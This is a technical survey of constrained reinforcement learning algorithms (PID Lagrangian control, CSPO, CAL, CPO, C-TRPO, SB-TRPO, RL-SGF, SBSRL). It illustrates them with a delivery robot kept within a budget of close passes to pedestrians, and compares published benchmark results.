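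$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,(\hat J_C - \hat J_{\text{prev}})^+\big).$$

Here $\Delta = \hat J_C - d$ is the current excess, $I$ is the running total of excesses, kept at zero or above, and $\hat J_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous batch's cost. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary method.

Adding a proportional term of 0.1 to the example changes its costs to 31, 29, 27, 25.5 and 24.6, before they settle near 25. The penalty is now strongest when the excess is largest and weakens as the cost approaches the budget. The derivative term can act before the cost exceeds the budget. With $K_D = 0.1$, a rise in cost from 20 to 24 adds 0.4 to the multiplier.

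In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, proportional control damped the oscillations of a simulated four-legged robot at four different cost limits. Derivative control removed the overshoot that remained in one of these tasks. Raising $K_I$ also stopped the oscillations, but the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Proportional control kept reward high while reducing the total amount by which cost exceeded its limit during training, which is essentially the strong measure of violation. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms because both react directly to a noisy cost estimate.

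Later results are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In a task with a car-like robot, PID control reduced average cost from 16.7 to 13.7, but the 99th percentile of episode cost rose from 64 to 83.

The settings also depend on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the right multiplier is 10 times larger, and the three gains need to change too. Group normalization in language-model training raises a similar problem. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost part of the update to match the size of the reward part, which made training nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances.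 The paper reports less oscillation, but so far only in simulation.

### Scaling the correction to the slope

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adjusts the correction to how strongly the cost responds to changes in the network's parameters. Let $g$ be the estimated excess over budget and $\nabla g$ its gradient with respect to those parameters. If the cost changed linearly, the shortest step back to the budget would have length $g/\|\nabla g\|$. For a given excess, the step is therefore shorter when the slope is steeper.

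Their algorithm builds this into the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \frac{\alpha\,\max(g,0)}{\|\nabla g\|^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The setting $\alpha$ is the fraction of the excess that the correction aims to remove, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the robot is 6 over budget and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the extra term is about 0.45 when the gradient has length 2 and about 0.05 when it has length 6. This is in effect proportional control whose strength depends on the slope. The extra term disappears as soon as the policy is back within budget, so it does not change the solutions of the constrained problem.

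Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25, using five random seeds and 20,000 steps per round. Each cell below gives the final reward, the average number of rounds needed to get back within the limit, and the number of rounds over the limit.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID control | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot driving to goals | 21.8 / 7.1 / 112 | 6.4 / 6.5 / 144 | 23.8 / 3.1 / 66 |
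| Simple robot pressing buttons | 9.1 / 5.1 / 83 | 1.4 / 5.0 / 125 | 10.2 / 3.7 / 104 |
| Four-legged runner | 3,134 / 14.0 / 122 | 3,190 / 8.9 / 135 | 3,232 / 5.2 / 123 |
| Half-cheetah runner | 1,841 / 26.3 / 110 | 2,798 / 9.3 / 118 | 2,008 / 8.2 / 40 |
| One-legged hopper | 607 / 20.7 / 83 | 1,579 / 9.5 / 114 | 1,692 / 2.3 / 13 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks and had fewer rounds over the limit on seven. PID control also recovered faster on seven tasks, but it had more rounds over the limit on seven. Having more rounds over the limit isn't necessarily a failure of control, because a policy whose true cost is exactly at the limit of 25 will exceed it in about half of its batches through noise alone. PID control's very low rewards on the first two tasks suggest that its settings didn't suit those tasks.

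It is harder to tell how much the slope matters. The closest comparison is with APPO, which adds a similar correction without adjusting for the slope. CSPO had fewer rounds over the limit on all nine tasks, but APPO recovered faster on three of them. CSPO's $\alpha$ was also chosen separately for navigation and locomotion tasks, while APPO had the same penalty setting throughout.

CSPO needs a good estimate of the gradient, but Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate may be noisy when costs are sparse. If one delivery accounts for all the cost in a batch, the estimate depends almost entirely on that delivery. If a batch contains no violations, the extra term vanishes, however unsafe the policy is.

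### Underestimated costs in replayed data

The methods above measure cost on fresh rollouts. Replay algorithms rely on the cost critic instead. *SGPC* (2026) gives the usual loss, which the policy update tries to make small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-Q_R(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda\,Q_C(s,\pi(s))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer. The update looks for actions with a low *predicted* cost, which leads to the bias that Gao and colleagues described: the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Suppose the robot has ten ways to pass a group of people, all with a true future cost of 10, and the critic's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten predictions will average about 6.9. The policy shifts towards that action, whose cost the critic has probably underestimated, and away from those it has overestimated.

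The error then spreads because the critic's target for one state includes its prediction for the next. If this selection introduces an underestimate of 1 at every step, the total error can grow towards 100 with a discount of 0.99. New rollouts eventually show the true cost of the chosen action, but only after the robot has taken it, and a large buffer weakens the correction.

A multiplier adds to the problem because its updates depend on comparing estimated cost with a budget. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that reward estimates can be far off and still be useful if they rank the actions correctly, but cost estimates also have to be accurate in absolute terms. If the true cost is 27, the critic predicts 24 and the budget lies between them, the multiplier falls when it should rise. Wu and colleagues tested a standard replay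 algorithm with a multiplier, comparing its predicted costs with average costs over 100 test episodes. They found severe underestimation and poor constraint satisfaction.

Their method, CAL, trains several cost critics from different random starting points and uses a deliberately high estimate:

$$Q_C^{\text{high}} = \text{mean} + k \times \text{standard deviation}.$$

If five critics predict costs of 18, 21, 24, 27 and 30, the mean is 24, which is within budget. Adding $k = 0.5$ standard deviations raises the estimate to 26.1, which exceeds the budget, so the multiplier rises. An action therefore gets a low cost estimate only if the critics' predictions are consistently low.

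Higher estimates also make the policy more cautious, which can reduce reward. CAL therefore adds a proportional term to the multiplier, which strengthens the penalty when cost is over budget and weakens it when cost is under budget. This stabilizes the policy, so new data concentrates on the states it visits. The critics then disagree less, and the safety margin shrinks.

Wu and colleagues tested each part separately. With $k = 0$, violations rose significantly, and on two tasks the final policy never met the constraint. Without the proportional term, cost oscillated severely. The full method matched the best on-policy algorithms on reward and constraint satisfaction with far fewer samples and violations.

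CAL was also tested on an advertising platform, where a policy bids on behalf of advertisers and has to meet each one's target return. The policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the next-best method and missed 17.3% of the targets, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the other four methods.

Disagreement between critics is a poor warning when violations are rare. If no critic has been trained on a violation in some situation, they may all predict a cost near zero, and the standard deviation adds almost nothing to the estimate. Wu and colleagues saw a version of this in a button-pressing task with sparse costs, where even the raised estimate did not overestimate the cost early in training. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still lists underestimated costs as a main reason why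 replay methods, including those with PID control, violate constraints, and describes exploring within the cost limit as an open problem.

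## Limiting each update with a constraint estimated from the samples

An adjustable penalty rises only after the robot has exceeded its cost budget. A trainer can instead use the current batch to predict the costs of possible new policies and consider only those predicted to stay within budget.

### Predicting the next policy's cost

Suppose the delivery robot meets one slow walker per delivery, and the trainer is considering a policy that squeezes past 10% of the time instead of 50%. Squeezing past has a cost advantage of +8 and waiting has one of −8, so the average cost advantage under the new probabilities is

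$$0.1 \times 8 - 0.9 \times 8 = -6.4.$$

The old policy averaged 31 close steps per delivery, so the new policy's predicted average is 24.6, just within the budget of 25.

With discounted costs, the general formula is

$$J_C(\pi') \approx J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the old policy, $\pi'$ is the new one, and $d^\pi$ describes how often the old policy visits each state. The right side is the cost *surrogate*. It would be exact if the states came from the new policy, but the trainer has no rollouts from that policy yet. The recorded actions also came from the old policy, which the trainer corrects with one importance weight per action. This leaves out any change in which states the robot visits.

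That change can make the surrogate underestimate the cost. Waiting might let a crowd build up around the robot, so that it meets one on every delivery instead of one in ten. If the update also made the robot bolder in crowds, with an average cost advantage of +2 there, the surrogate would add only $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ and predict a cost of 24.8. The true cost would be $31 - 6.4 + 2 = 26.6$, which is over budget. The surrogate is most reliable for small changes to the policy, so methods that use it also limit the size of each update.

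### One update of Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, is the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues built on this surrogate. Its four estimates from each batch are the reward gradient $g$, the cost gradient $b$, the excess over budget $c = \hat J_C - d$, and a matrix $H$ that measures how quickly the action probabilities shift. It then looks for the parameter change $x$ that solves

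$$\max_x\ g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \quad \tfrac12 x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

The first condition keeps the predicted cost within budget. The second defines the *trust region*, which limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies to about $\delta$. Achiam and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.01. With two equally likely actions, this lets the probability of one fall from 50% to about 43%. But the divergence is averaged over states, so a large change in a rare state adds little to it. If the slow-walker decision takes up one step in 1,000, reducing an action's probability from 50% to 10% there adds only 0.0004 to the average.

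Suppose reward rises by 100 per unit of movement in its steepest direction, and cost rises by 50 per unit in its own. The two directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.2. If $H$ is the identity matrix, the longest permitted step is $\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.141$. The robot is 6 over budget, so CPO needs a step that is predicted to cut cost by at least 6.

| Step | Predicted change in cost | Predicted change in reward |
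|---|---|---|
| Greatest increase in reward | +1.4 | +14.1 |
| CPO's solution | −6.0 | +4.9 |
| Greatest reduction in cost | −7.1 | −2.8 |

CPO's solution has the form

$$x = \frac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}(g - \nu b).$$

Here $\nu$ acts as the multiplier on cost, but CPO recomputes it from each batch, so it doesn't accumulate past violations of the cost limit. With a single constraint, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ both have a direct formula. Inverting $H$ for a neural network takes too much computation, so CPO uses the conjugate gradient method to approximate the products it needs.

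The true surrogate is curved, so the linear solution may break one of the limits. CPO therefore runs a *line search*, which recalculates the surrogate cost and the divergence for the proposed policy and shortens the step until both are acceptable. The line search uses the same batch, so it can correct errors from the linear approximation but not sampling errors or changes in the states visited. Shortening the step also helps less when the policy is already over budget, because half of CPO's step in the example would cut the predicted cost by only 3.

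If the robot were 10 over budget, no step in the trust region would be enough. CPO would then ignore reward and take the step that reduces cost fastest:

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\;H^{-1} b.$$

Every part of the calculation relies on noisy estimates. Achiam and colleagues used batches of 50,000 or 100,000 steps, but a batch for their humanoid robot contained only 50 rollouts of 1,000 steps. They also found that estimating cost advantages with a lot of weight on recorded costs far in the future greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps. If the estimated gradient is twice the true one, a step meant to cut cost by 6 cuts it by only 3.

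### The worst-case bound

If a feasible step exists and the estimates are exact, Achiam and colleagues prove that

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

To find $\epsilon_C$, average the cost advantage over the new policy's actions in each state, then take the largest absolute value across all states. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the possible excess is

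$$\frac{0.141 \times 0.99}{0.01^2}\,\epsilon_C \approx 1{,}400\,\epsilon_C.$$

Achiam and colleagues' experiments used a discount of 0.995, which raises the factor to about 5,600.

These numbers are far too large to guarantee that a policy meets the constraint. In the slow-walker example, $\epsilon_C$ is at least 6.4, so the bound allows an excess of about 9,000. If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. With $\epsilon_C = 1$, keeping the excess below 1 would require a trust region about two million times smaller. The bound also doesn't account for sampling error or cover the steps CPO takes when no feasible step exists.

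The bound is still useful for designing algorithms. It guarantees that the error vanishes as the trust region shrinks, and it shows that long horizons are a particular problem, since a tenfold increase in $1/(1-\gamma)$ makes the factor about 100 times larger. It also justifies limiting the *average* divergence, which a trainer can estimate from rollouts, whereas some earlier bounds depended on the largest divergence in any state, including states no rollout had visited.

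Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that builds the possible error into the constraint, so that with exact estimates it never exceeds the budget. They didn't use it because its steps would be too small when the discount factor is close to 1. Instead, in most of their tasks, they added a safety margin to the cost, a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. In their comparison, this margin almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors.

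### CPO's costs during training

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on the circle task from their fixed-penalty experiment and on a task in which robots collect apples while avoiding bombs. They used 5 random seeds for a simple point robot and 10 for a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The method they compared with CPO updated its multiplier gradually but used the same trust region.

CPO's cost soon settled near the limit in every task, while the comparison method often exceeded the limit or became too cautious. In the circle task, the comparison method kept the four-legged robot's cost close to the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run. The cost then spiked because the multiplier couldn't rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations by the point robot but could greatly reduce its reward.

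These results support computing the multiplier afresh, but they give less information about the number of violations, because Achiam and colleagues show costs only as curves averaged over seeds, and most of the curves include the safety margin.

### Estimating cost over a finite episode

CPO's surrogate also assumes discounted costs, because its formula divides by $1-\gamma$ and is undefined at $\gamma = 1$. Most benchmarks instead limit the undiscounted total over an episode of fixed length. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this mismatch. In a simple task where cost depended only on position along a line, the surrogate's error was sometimes larger than the change in cost it was meant to predict.

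A robot that drifts sideways shows why. Let it drift $\theta$ metres per step, and let the cost of each step be its distance from the starting line. Over 1,000 steps the total cost is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{999} t\,\theta = 499{,}500\,\theta.$$

Increasing $\theta$ by 0.0001 therefore adds about 50 to the total. With a discount of 0.99, the calculated increase is only about 1, because most of the cost comes late in the episode.

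Dai and colleagues' *gradient-based estimation* calculates the slope of the undiscounted total directly. It needs a simulator in which each next state is a differentiable function of the current state and action. The algorithm follows a small parameter change through the recorded trajectory: the change alters the first action, which alters the next state, which alters the next action, and so on. Adding up the effects on cost at every step gives the gradient $\nabla J_C(\theta)$, and the predicted cost after a parameter change $x$ is

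$$\hat J_C(\theta + x) = J_C(\theta) + x^\top \nabla J_C(\theta).$$

For the drifting robot, this prediction is exact. In general, the error for a step $x$ is at most $\tfrac12\epsilon\|x\|^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the greatest curvature of the cost along the step. Halving the step at a given curvature therefore quarters the maximum error. Dai and colleagues' algorithm, CGPO, uses this prediction in a constrained problem like CPO's, but with a trust region that directly limits the parameter change. They report that CGPO successfully predicted the next policy's cost in tasks with differentiable dynamics, where the existing algorithms did not.

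The method corrects a real mismatch, but it requires differentiable dynamics and a differentiable cost as well as rollouts. A simulator can differentiate the motion of a robot's wheels, but nobody has an exact differentiable model of how pedestrians react. A yes-or-no cost has zero gradient everywhere except at its threshold, so the designer would need a graded cost instead. Gradients can also vanish or explode over long trajectories.

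### Narrowing the trust region near the budget

*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) points out that CPO's constraint has no effect until the policy is close to its budget. In the earlier example, the step with the greatest reward increase adds 1.4 to the predicted cost. CPO would not restrict this step for a policy with a measured cost of 23, even though a small sampling error could put the new policy over the budget of 25.

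Their algorithm, C-TRPO, uses a measure of distance between policies that also depends on cost. Let $m$ be the remaining margin below the budget and $a$ the predicted rise in cost. C-TRPO adds this term to the KL divergence:

$$\beta\left[a - (m-a)\log\frac{m}{m-a}\right] \approx \frac{\beta a^2}{2m},$$

where the approximation holds for small $a$. Any policy with a predicted cost above the budget counts as infinitely far away. With $\beta = 1$ and a trust region of 0.01, a robot with a margin of 3 close steps can raise its predicted cost by at most 0.24 in one update. With a margin of 0.5, the most it can add is about 0.1. Near the budget, C-TRPO therefore favours changes that raise reward without changing cost much. These figures depend on the units of cost, so a suitable $\beta$ for cost per episode may not suit cost per step.

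Every policy in the trust region would be within budget if the trainer could calculate the distance exactly, but C-TRPO estimates the margin and the cost advantages from rollouts, as CPO does. When Milosevic and colleagues added noise to the cost critic for a four-legged runner, violations during training increased. If the measured cost exceeds the budget, C-TRPO updates the policy only to reduce cost until the cost falls to 80% of the budget, which would be 20 for the delivery robot.

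Milosevic and colleagues ran eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 5 seeds and 10 million steps each. The table gives the strong regret in cost (the sum of all excesses over the limit during training), followed by the final reward. P3O uses a penalty with a preset weight.

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged runner | 1,324 / 3,107 | 244 / 3,099 | 11 / 3,123 |
| Half-cheetah runner | 1,142 / 2,824 | 105 / 2,834 | 228 / 3,020 |
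| One-legged hopper | 3,568 / 1,696 | 1,056 / 1,669 | 14 / 1,634 |
| Humanoid | 117 / 5,570 | 186 / 5,513 | 0 / 5,492 |
| Racing car circling | 2,247 / 29.8 | 1,466 / 30.3 | 1,368 / 0.9 |
| Simple robot driving to goals | 2,532 / 20.4 | 2,460 / 20.9 | 1,215 / 5.7 |
| Simple robot pushing an object | 2,701 / 0.7 | 2,626 / 0.9 | 832 / 0.7 |
| Car-like robot pressing buttons | 6,067 / 1.1 | 6,300 / 1.0 | 12,134 / 0.2 |

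C-TRPO's excesses were far smaller than CPO's for three of the four running robots and about a third smaller for the racing car. In the other four tasks, it did about the same or slightly worse. Part of the overall improvement comes from the 80% rule, but C-TRPO without the rule still had smaller excesses than CPO with it.

The comparison with P3O is less favourable to C-TRPO. Milosevic and colleagues say that P3O keeps its excesses small by giving up reward, which fits the results for the racing car and the goal task. But for the running robots, P3O earned about as much reward as C-TRPO and had smaller excesses in three of the four tasks. A well-chosen fixed penalty can evidently do better than a more elaborate constraint, at least where the limit is on speed.

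### A budget of zero

A ban on violations creates a different problem for CPO. If the delivery robot averages 31 close steps and the budget is 0, no small update can meet the budget. As long as a single update can't reach zero, CPO makes updates that only reduce cost.

This can lead to a policy that is safe but useless. *SB-TRPO* proves this for a small example that resembles the following choice of route. A busy street is the only way to earn a reward, and the robot can drive down it safely if it waits behind people. At first it sometimes squeezes past them. CPO reduces the cost partly by making the robot less likely to enter the street at all, and never raises that probability again, even after the robot has learned to wait.

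SB-TRPO, the paper's algorithm, requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cut in cost (75% in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. It does this by mixing the step that raises reward fastest with the step that cuts cost fastest. In the earlier numerical example, the required cut is $0.75 \times 7.1 = 5.3$. A mixture of 21% reward step and 79% cost step achieves this and changes reward by +0.7 instead of −2.8. The best possible step with the same cut would raise reward by 7.0, but calculating it can be numerically unstable for large networks.

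In problems with finitely many states and actions, an exact version of this update converges to the lowest achievable cost, and to the highest reward among policies with that cost. The practical version has weaker guarantees, which require accurate gradients and small steps. It guarantees no loss of reward only when the cost-cutting step doesn't lower reward.

SB-TRPO doesn't need a cost critic, because estimates taken directly from the recorded rollouts worked about as well after a small change to the required fraction. Leaving out the critics cut computation by more than a factor of ten. The tests covered seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 5 seeds and 20 million steps per run. The table gives the percentage of episodes without a violation at the end of training, followed by average reward.

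| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car circling within boundaries | 99% / 0.96 | 97% / 0.56 | 99% / 7.5 |
| Simple robot pushing an object | 77% / −1.6 | 83% / −1.7 | 79% / 0.43 |
| Car-like robot pushing an object | 93% / −1.4 | 88% / −1.3 | 71% / 0.53 |
| Simple robot driving to goals | 86% / −1.5 | 88% / −2.5 | 68% / 2.4 |
| Car-like robot driving to goals | 82% / −0.89 | 89% / −2.1 | 66% / 2.1 |
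| One-legged hopper | 100% / 880 | 100% / 4.2 | 100% / 860 |
| Swimmer | 99% / −3.8 | 97% / −18 | 98% / 49 |

SB-TRPO avoids the collapse in reward, but it has more violations in three of the tasks. About a third of its goal-driving episodes contain a violation, which is far from meeting a hard constraint. The researchers recommend adding safeguards at deployment. They don't address safety during training, so these results don't show how many violations the robots committed while learning.

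### Collecting enough episodes for the next policy to be safe

A trainer who needs every policy during training to be safe has to know how many episodes to collect before each update. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) gives a formula for this number. If the current policy is safe and the trainer collects enough episodes, the paper's algorithm, RL-SGF, produces another safe policy with a chosen probability. The trainer can therefore stop after any update and still have a policy that is probably safe.

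Let $V$ be the expected cost minus the budget, so that a safe policy has $V \le 0$. RL-SGF chooses a parameter change $x$ that raises reward while satisfying

$$\alpha h V + \nabla V^\top x + \frac{1}{2h}\|x\|^2 \le 0,$$

where $\alpha$ and $h$ are settings. The last term allows for the curvature that a linear prediction leaves out. If $h$ is small enough for this allowance to cover the true curvature, the new policy has $V' \le (1-\alpha h)V$. With $\alpha h = 0.5$, a policy that is 4 below budget can use at most 2 of that margin in one update, and at most half of what remains in the next.

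This guarantee needs exact values of $V$ and its gradient. To allow for sampling error, RL-SGF requires more than

$$\max\left\{\frac{2\tilde\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)}{M^2},\ \frac{2n\bar\sigma^2\ln(n/\delta)}{M^2}\right\}$$

episodes to make the next policy safe with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Here $\delta$ is a failure probability and not the size of a trust region, $n$ is the number of policy parameters, and $M$ is roughly the margin left after the update. The constants $\tilde\sigma$ and $\bar\sigma$ come from the largest possible cost and gradient terms in an episode. The first expression covers the error in the cost, and the second covers the error in its gradient.

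A task like the delivery robot's requires an enormous number of episodes. With a discount of 0.99 and costs of 0 or 1, $\tilde\sigma$ is about 100. If $M$ is 0.5 and the next policy has to be safe with 95% probability, estimating the cost takes about 295,000 episodes. For a small network with 5,000 parameters, where the logarithm of each action probability has a slope of at most 1, estimating the gradient takes about $5 \times 10^{13}$ episodes. Because the proof has to allow for the worst possible noise in every parameter, far fewer episodes may be enough in practice, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

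The probability also covers only one update. Spreading a 5% risk over 100 updates leaves 0.05% for each. This only slightly more than doubles the number of episodes needed for the cost estimate, because the formula depends on the logarithm of $1/\delta$. A harder problem is that $M$ comes from the sampled estimates. Mestres and colleagues suggest collecting more episodes until the condition holds, but this weakens the guarantee in the same way as repeating a failed safety test.

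RL-SGF can also start from a policy whose estimated cost is slightly over budget, provided the next step reduces that cost enough. The further over budget the policy is, the harder this becomes.

### Limiting the update without a cost gradient

Estimating the gradient takes nearly all of those episodes, so it would help to avoid it. Cao and Borrelli's sampling-based weight-space projection restricts changes to the network's weights using rollouts and smoothness bounds instead of cost gradients.

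A simple case shows how such a bound works. If moving the weights by one unit can never change the cost by more than 50, a policy with a true cost of 22 can move by

$$\frac{25-22}{50} = 0.06$$

in any direction and stay within budget. If the reward update proposes a step of 0.14, shortening it to 0.06 makes it safe.

Without a gradient, though, the trainer can't tell which directions lower the cost, so a bound of this kind limits helpful changes as much as harmful ones. At a true cost of 25, it permits no change. The trainer must also know the smoothness bound in advance. The largest change seen among sampled policies may underestimate this bound, because an unsampled change in the weights could raise the cost faster.

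## Rollouts generated inside a learned model

Testing an unfinished policy on a real pavement puts people at risk, and guarantees based on real rollouts can require hundreds of thousands of episodes. A trainer can instead use recorded transitions to fit a model of the environment, usually a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The trainer starts from a recorded state, then alternates between letting the policy choose an action and using the model to predict the next state, which produces an artificial rollout. The delivery robot can get too close to a person in this rollout without endangering anyone.

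Predicted rollouts are quick to generate, so the trainer can make sampling error very small. If the cost per delivery has a standard deviation of 20, the average over 100,000 predicted deliveries has a standard error of 0.06. But this average estimates the cost in the model. If pedestrians step aside more readily in the model than in reality, the average could settle at 22 when the true cost is 28, and more predicted rollouts wouldn't reveal the difference.

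### How errors grow along a rollout

Each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so errors accumulate. Suppose the model adds an error of 1 cm to the distance between the robot and a pedestrian at every step, and any existing error is multiplied by $L$. After $t$ steps the error is

$$\frac{L^t-1}{L-1}\ \text{cm}.$$

With $L = 1.05$, the error is 13 cm after 10 steps and 2.1 metres after 50, which is too large to tell whether the robot came within one metre of the pedestrian. With $L = 0.9$, the error never exceeds 10 cm. Errors might shrink if the robot keeps steering back to a fixed route. They are more likely to grow in a crowd, where a small difference in position can change which side somebody passes on.

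### Why an optimizer finds the model's mistakes

Suppose 1,000 shortcuts through a crowd all bring the robot too close to people, and the model correctly predicts this for 990 of them. For a shortcut chosen at random, the model would be right 99% of the time. But an optimizer that selects the fastest route with no predicted violations rejects those 990 and picks one of the ten that the model wrongly predicts to be safe. As with a cost critic's underestimates, the mistake shows up only when the robot drives the route.

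Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, give the example of a robot whose slightly wrong model predicts that the fastest route is clear when it may pass through flames. They train several networks on different subsets of the data and count a step as a violation if any network predicts one. As with CAL's cost critics, this doesn't help if all the networks make the same mistake.

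### Ranking candidates by violation and then reward

To choose actions, Liu and colleagues adapt a method from Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The original method searches for a policy by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a set of candidate policies from a probability distribution over the policy's parameters.
2. Estimate each candidate's reward and cost from rollouts.
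3. Rank the candidates within budget by reward, followed by the others in order of how far they exceed the budget. Keep the best few.
4. Fit the distribution to those few and draw again.

Suppose the only parameter is the robot's top speed in a crowd. The first candidates are 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 metres per second, with costs of 29, 38, 52 and 70. All exceed the budget of 25, so the method keeps the two with the lowest costs and draws the next candidates from around 1.3. Once some candidates have costs below 25, it gives priority to the fastest of them.

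The method needs no multiplier, and Wen and Topcu found that it could learn a policy that meets the constraint even when the initial policy does not. Evaluating the faster candidates on a real robot would endanger people, which is a good reason to evaluate them in a model. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) extends the ranking to several constraints, comparing candidates first by the number of constraints they break and then by the total amount by which they exceed the limits. A candidate that breaks one constraint badly therefore ranks above one that breaks two slightly.

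Liu and colleagues search over short sequences of actions instead of policies. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the real state and plans again, so prediction errors have only a few steps to accumulate. In Safety Gym, they report far fewer constraint violations than existing methods, and several orders of magnitude better sample efficiency than constrained model-free methods.

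### Meeting the constraint in every sampled model

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also uses several models, but requires the policy to stay within budget in each one. Its algorithm, SBSRL, models the environment with a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the next state for any state and action and gives a standard deviation that is smaller near recorded data. Each random function drawn from the Gaussian process is one complete, plausible model of the environment.

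SBSRL draws $M$ such functions, $f^1$ to $f^M$, before training. Before each episode, it looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi,\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi,f^m) \le d-\Delta \ \text{ for every } m, \quad J_\sigma(\pi,\mu) \ge e.$$

Here $\mu$ is the Gaussian process's average prediction, and $\Delta$ is a safety margin for the gap between the true environment and the closest sampled function. $J_\sigma$ is the total uncertainty along the predicted rollout, and $e$ is its threshold.

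Suppose five sampled functions predict costs of 14, 17, 19, 22 and 31 for a policy. Their average is 20.6, which is within the budget of 25, but SBSRL rejects the policy because one function predicts 31. After each episode, SBSRL updates the Gaussian process and clips the sampled functions to the new confidence range. If this lowers the prediction of 31 to 23, SBSRL can use the policy, provided $\Delta$ is at most 2.

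Liu and colleagues' rule is stricter when the budget isn't zero, because it adds up the worst prediction at each step. If five models each predict ten close steps at different times, each model's total is 10, which is within budget, but the total under this rule is 50.

The constraint on $J_\sigma$ makes the robot explore. If the most rewarding safe policy already passes through enough uncertain situations, the constraint has no effect. Otherwise the robot has to choose a less familiar route that still meets the cost constraint in every sampled function. Many other algorithms instead add an uncertainty bonus to the reward, which requires tuning the size of the bonus. When no safe policy can reach the threshold, SBSRL stops exploring and returns the most rewarding safe policy.

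### What SBSRL's guarantee assumes

The safety guarantee needs three assumptions about the environment and the trainer's prior knowledge:

- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution and are independent from step to step.
- The trainer has an initial model and knows a bound on how much the true environment can differ from it. The bound limits both the size and the irregularity of the difference.
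- At least one policy stays below the budget, by some margin, in every environment that the initial model and its bound allow.

For the delivery robot, the initial safe policy might be to move slowly and stop whenever somebody comes near. Vignola and colleagues argue that some knowledge of this kind is necessary, because without it nobody can certify any policy as safe before the first episode.

If SBSRL also draws enough functions, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy it runs during training meets the constraint on expected cost. This guarantee is stronger than RL-SGF's, which covers one update at a time. Individual deliveries can still exceed 25 close steps.

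Under further smoothness conditions, SBSRL stops after a finite number of episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach from an initial safe policy through a continuous series of safe policies. If every path to a better policy passes through unsafe policies, SBSRL may never find it.

The number of functions needed can be enormous. If each has a chance $p$ of being within a distance $\zeta$ of the true environment everywhere, the trainer needs

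$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

of them to include at least one that close, with probability $1-\delta$. In the proof, $p$ shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables. If the chance is 5% for each variable and $\delta$ is 5%, two variables require about 1,200 functions and seven require 3.8 billion.

The safety margin is also demanding:

$$\Delta = \zeta\sqrt{k}\,\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

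where $k$ is the number of state variables, $T$ is the episode length, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ is the size of the random disturbances. The length appears squared because an error at any step can affect the cost of all later ones. Take a robot with four position variables, 1,000 steps per episode and disturbances of 1 cm. Keeping the margin to one close step requires a sampled function that is accurate to 5 nanometres. Vignola and colleagues describe their bound on the number of functions as a worst case and found that far fewer were enough in practice.

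### SBSRL's experiments

The first experiments tested SBSRL on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, with 30 sampled functions and five random seeds. It met the constraint in every episode and earned nearly optimal reward. A version that checked only the average prediction violated the constraint in both tasks, which is good evidence for checking several models.

These runs departed from the theory by drawing a new random prediction at each step instead of keeping whole functions, and by enforcing the constraints with fixed penalties. In a separate comparison, runs that kept whole functions also had no observed violations.

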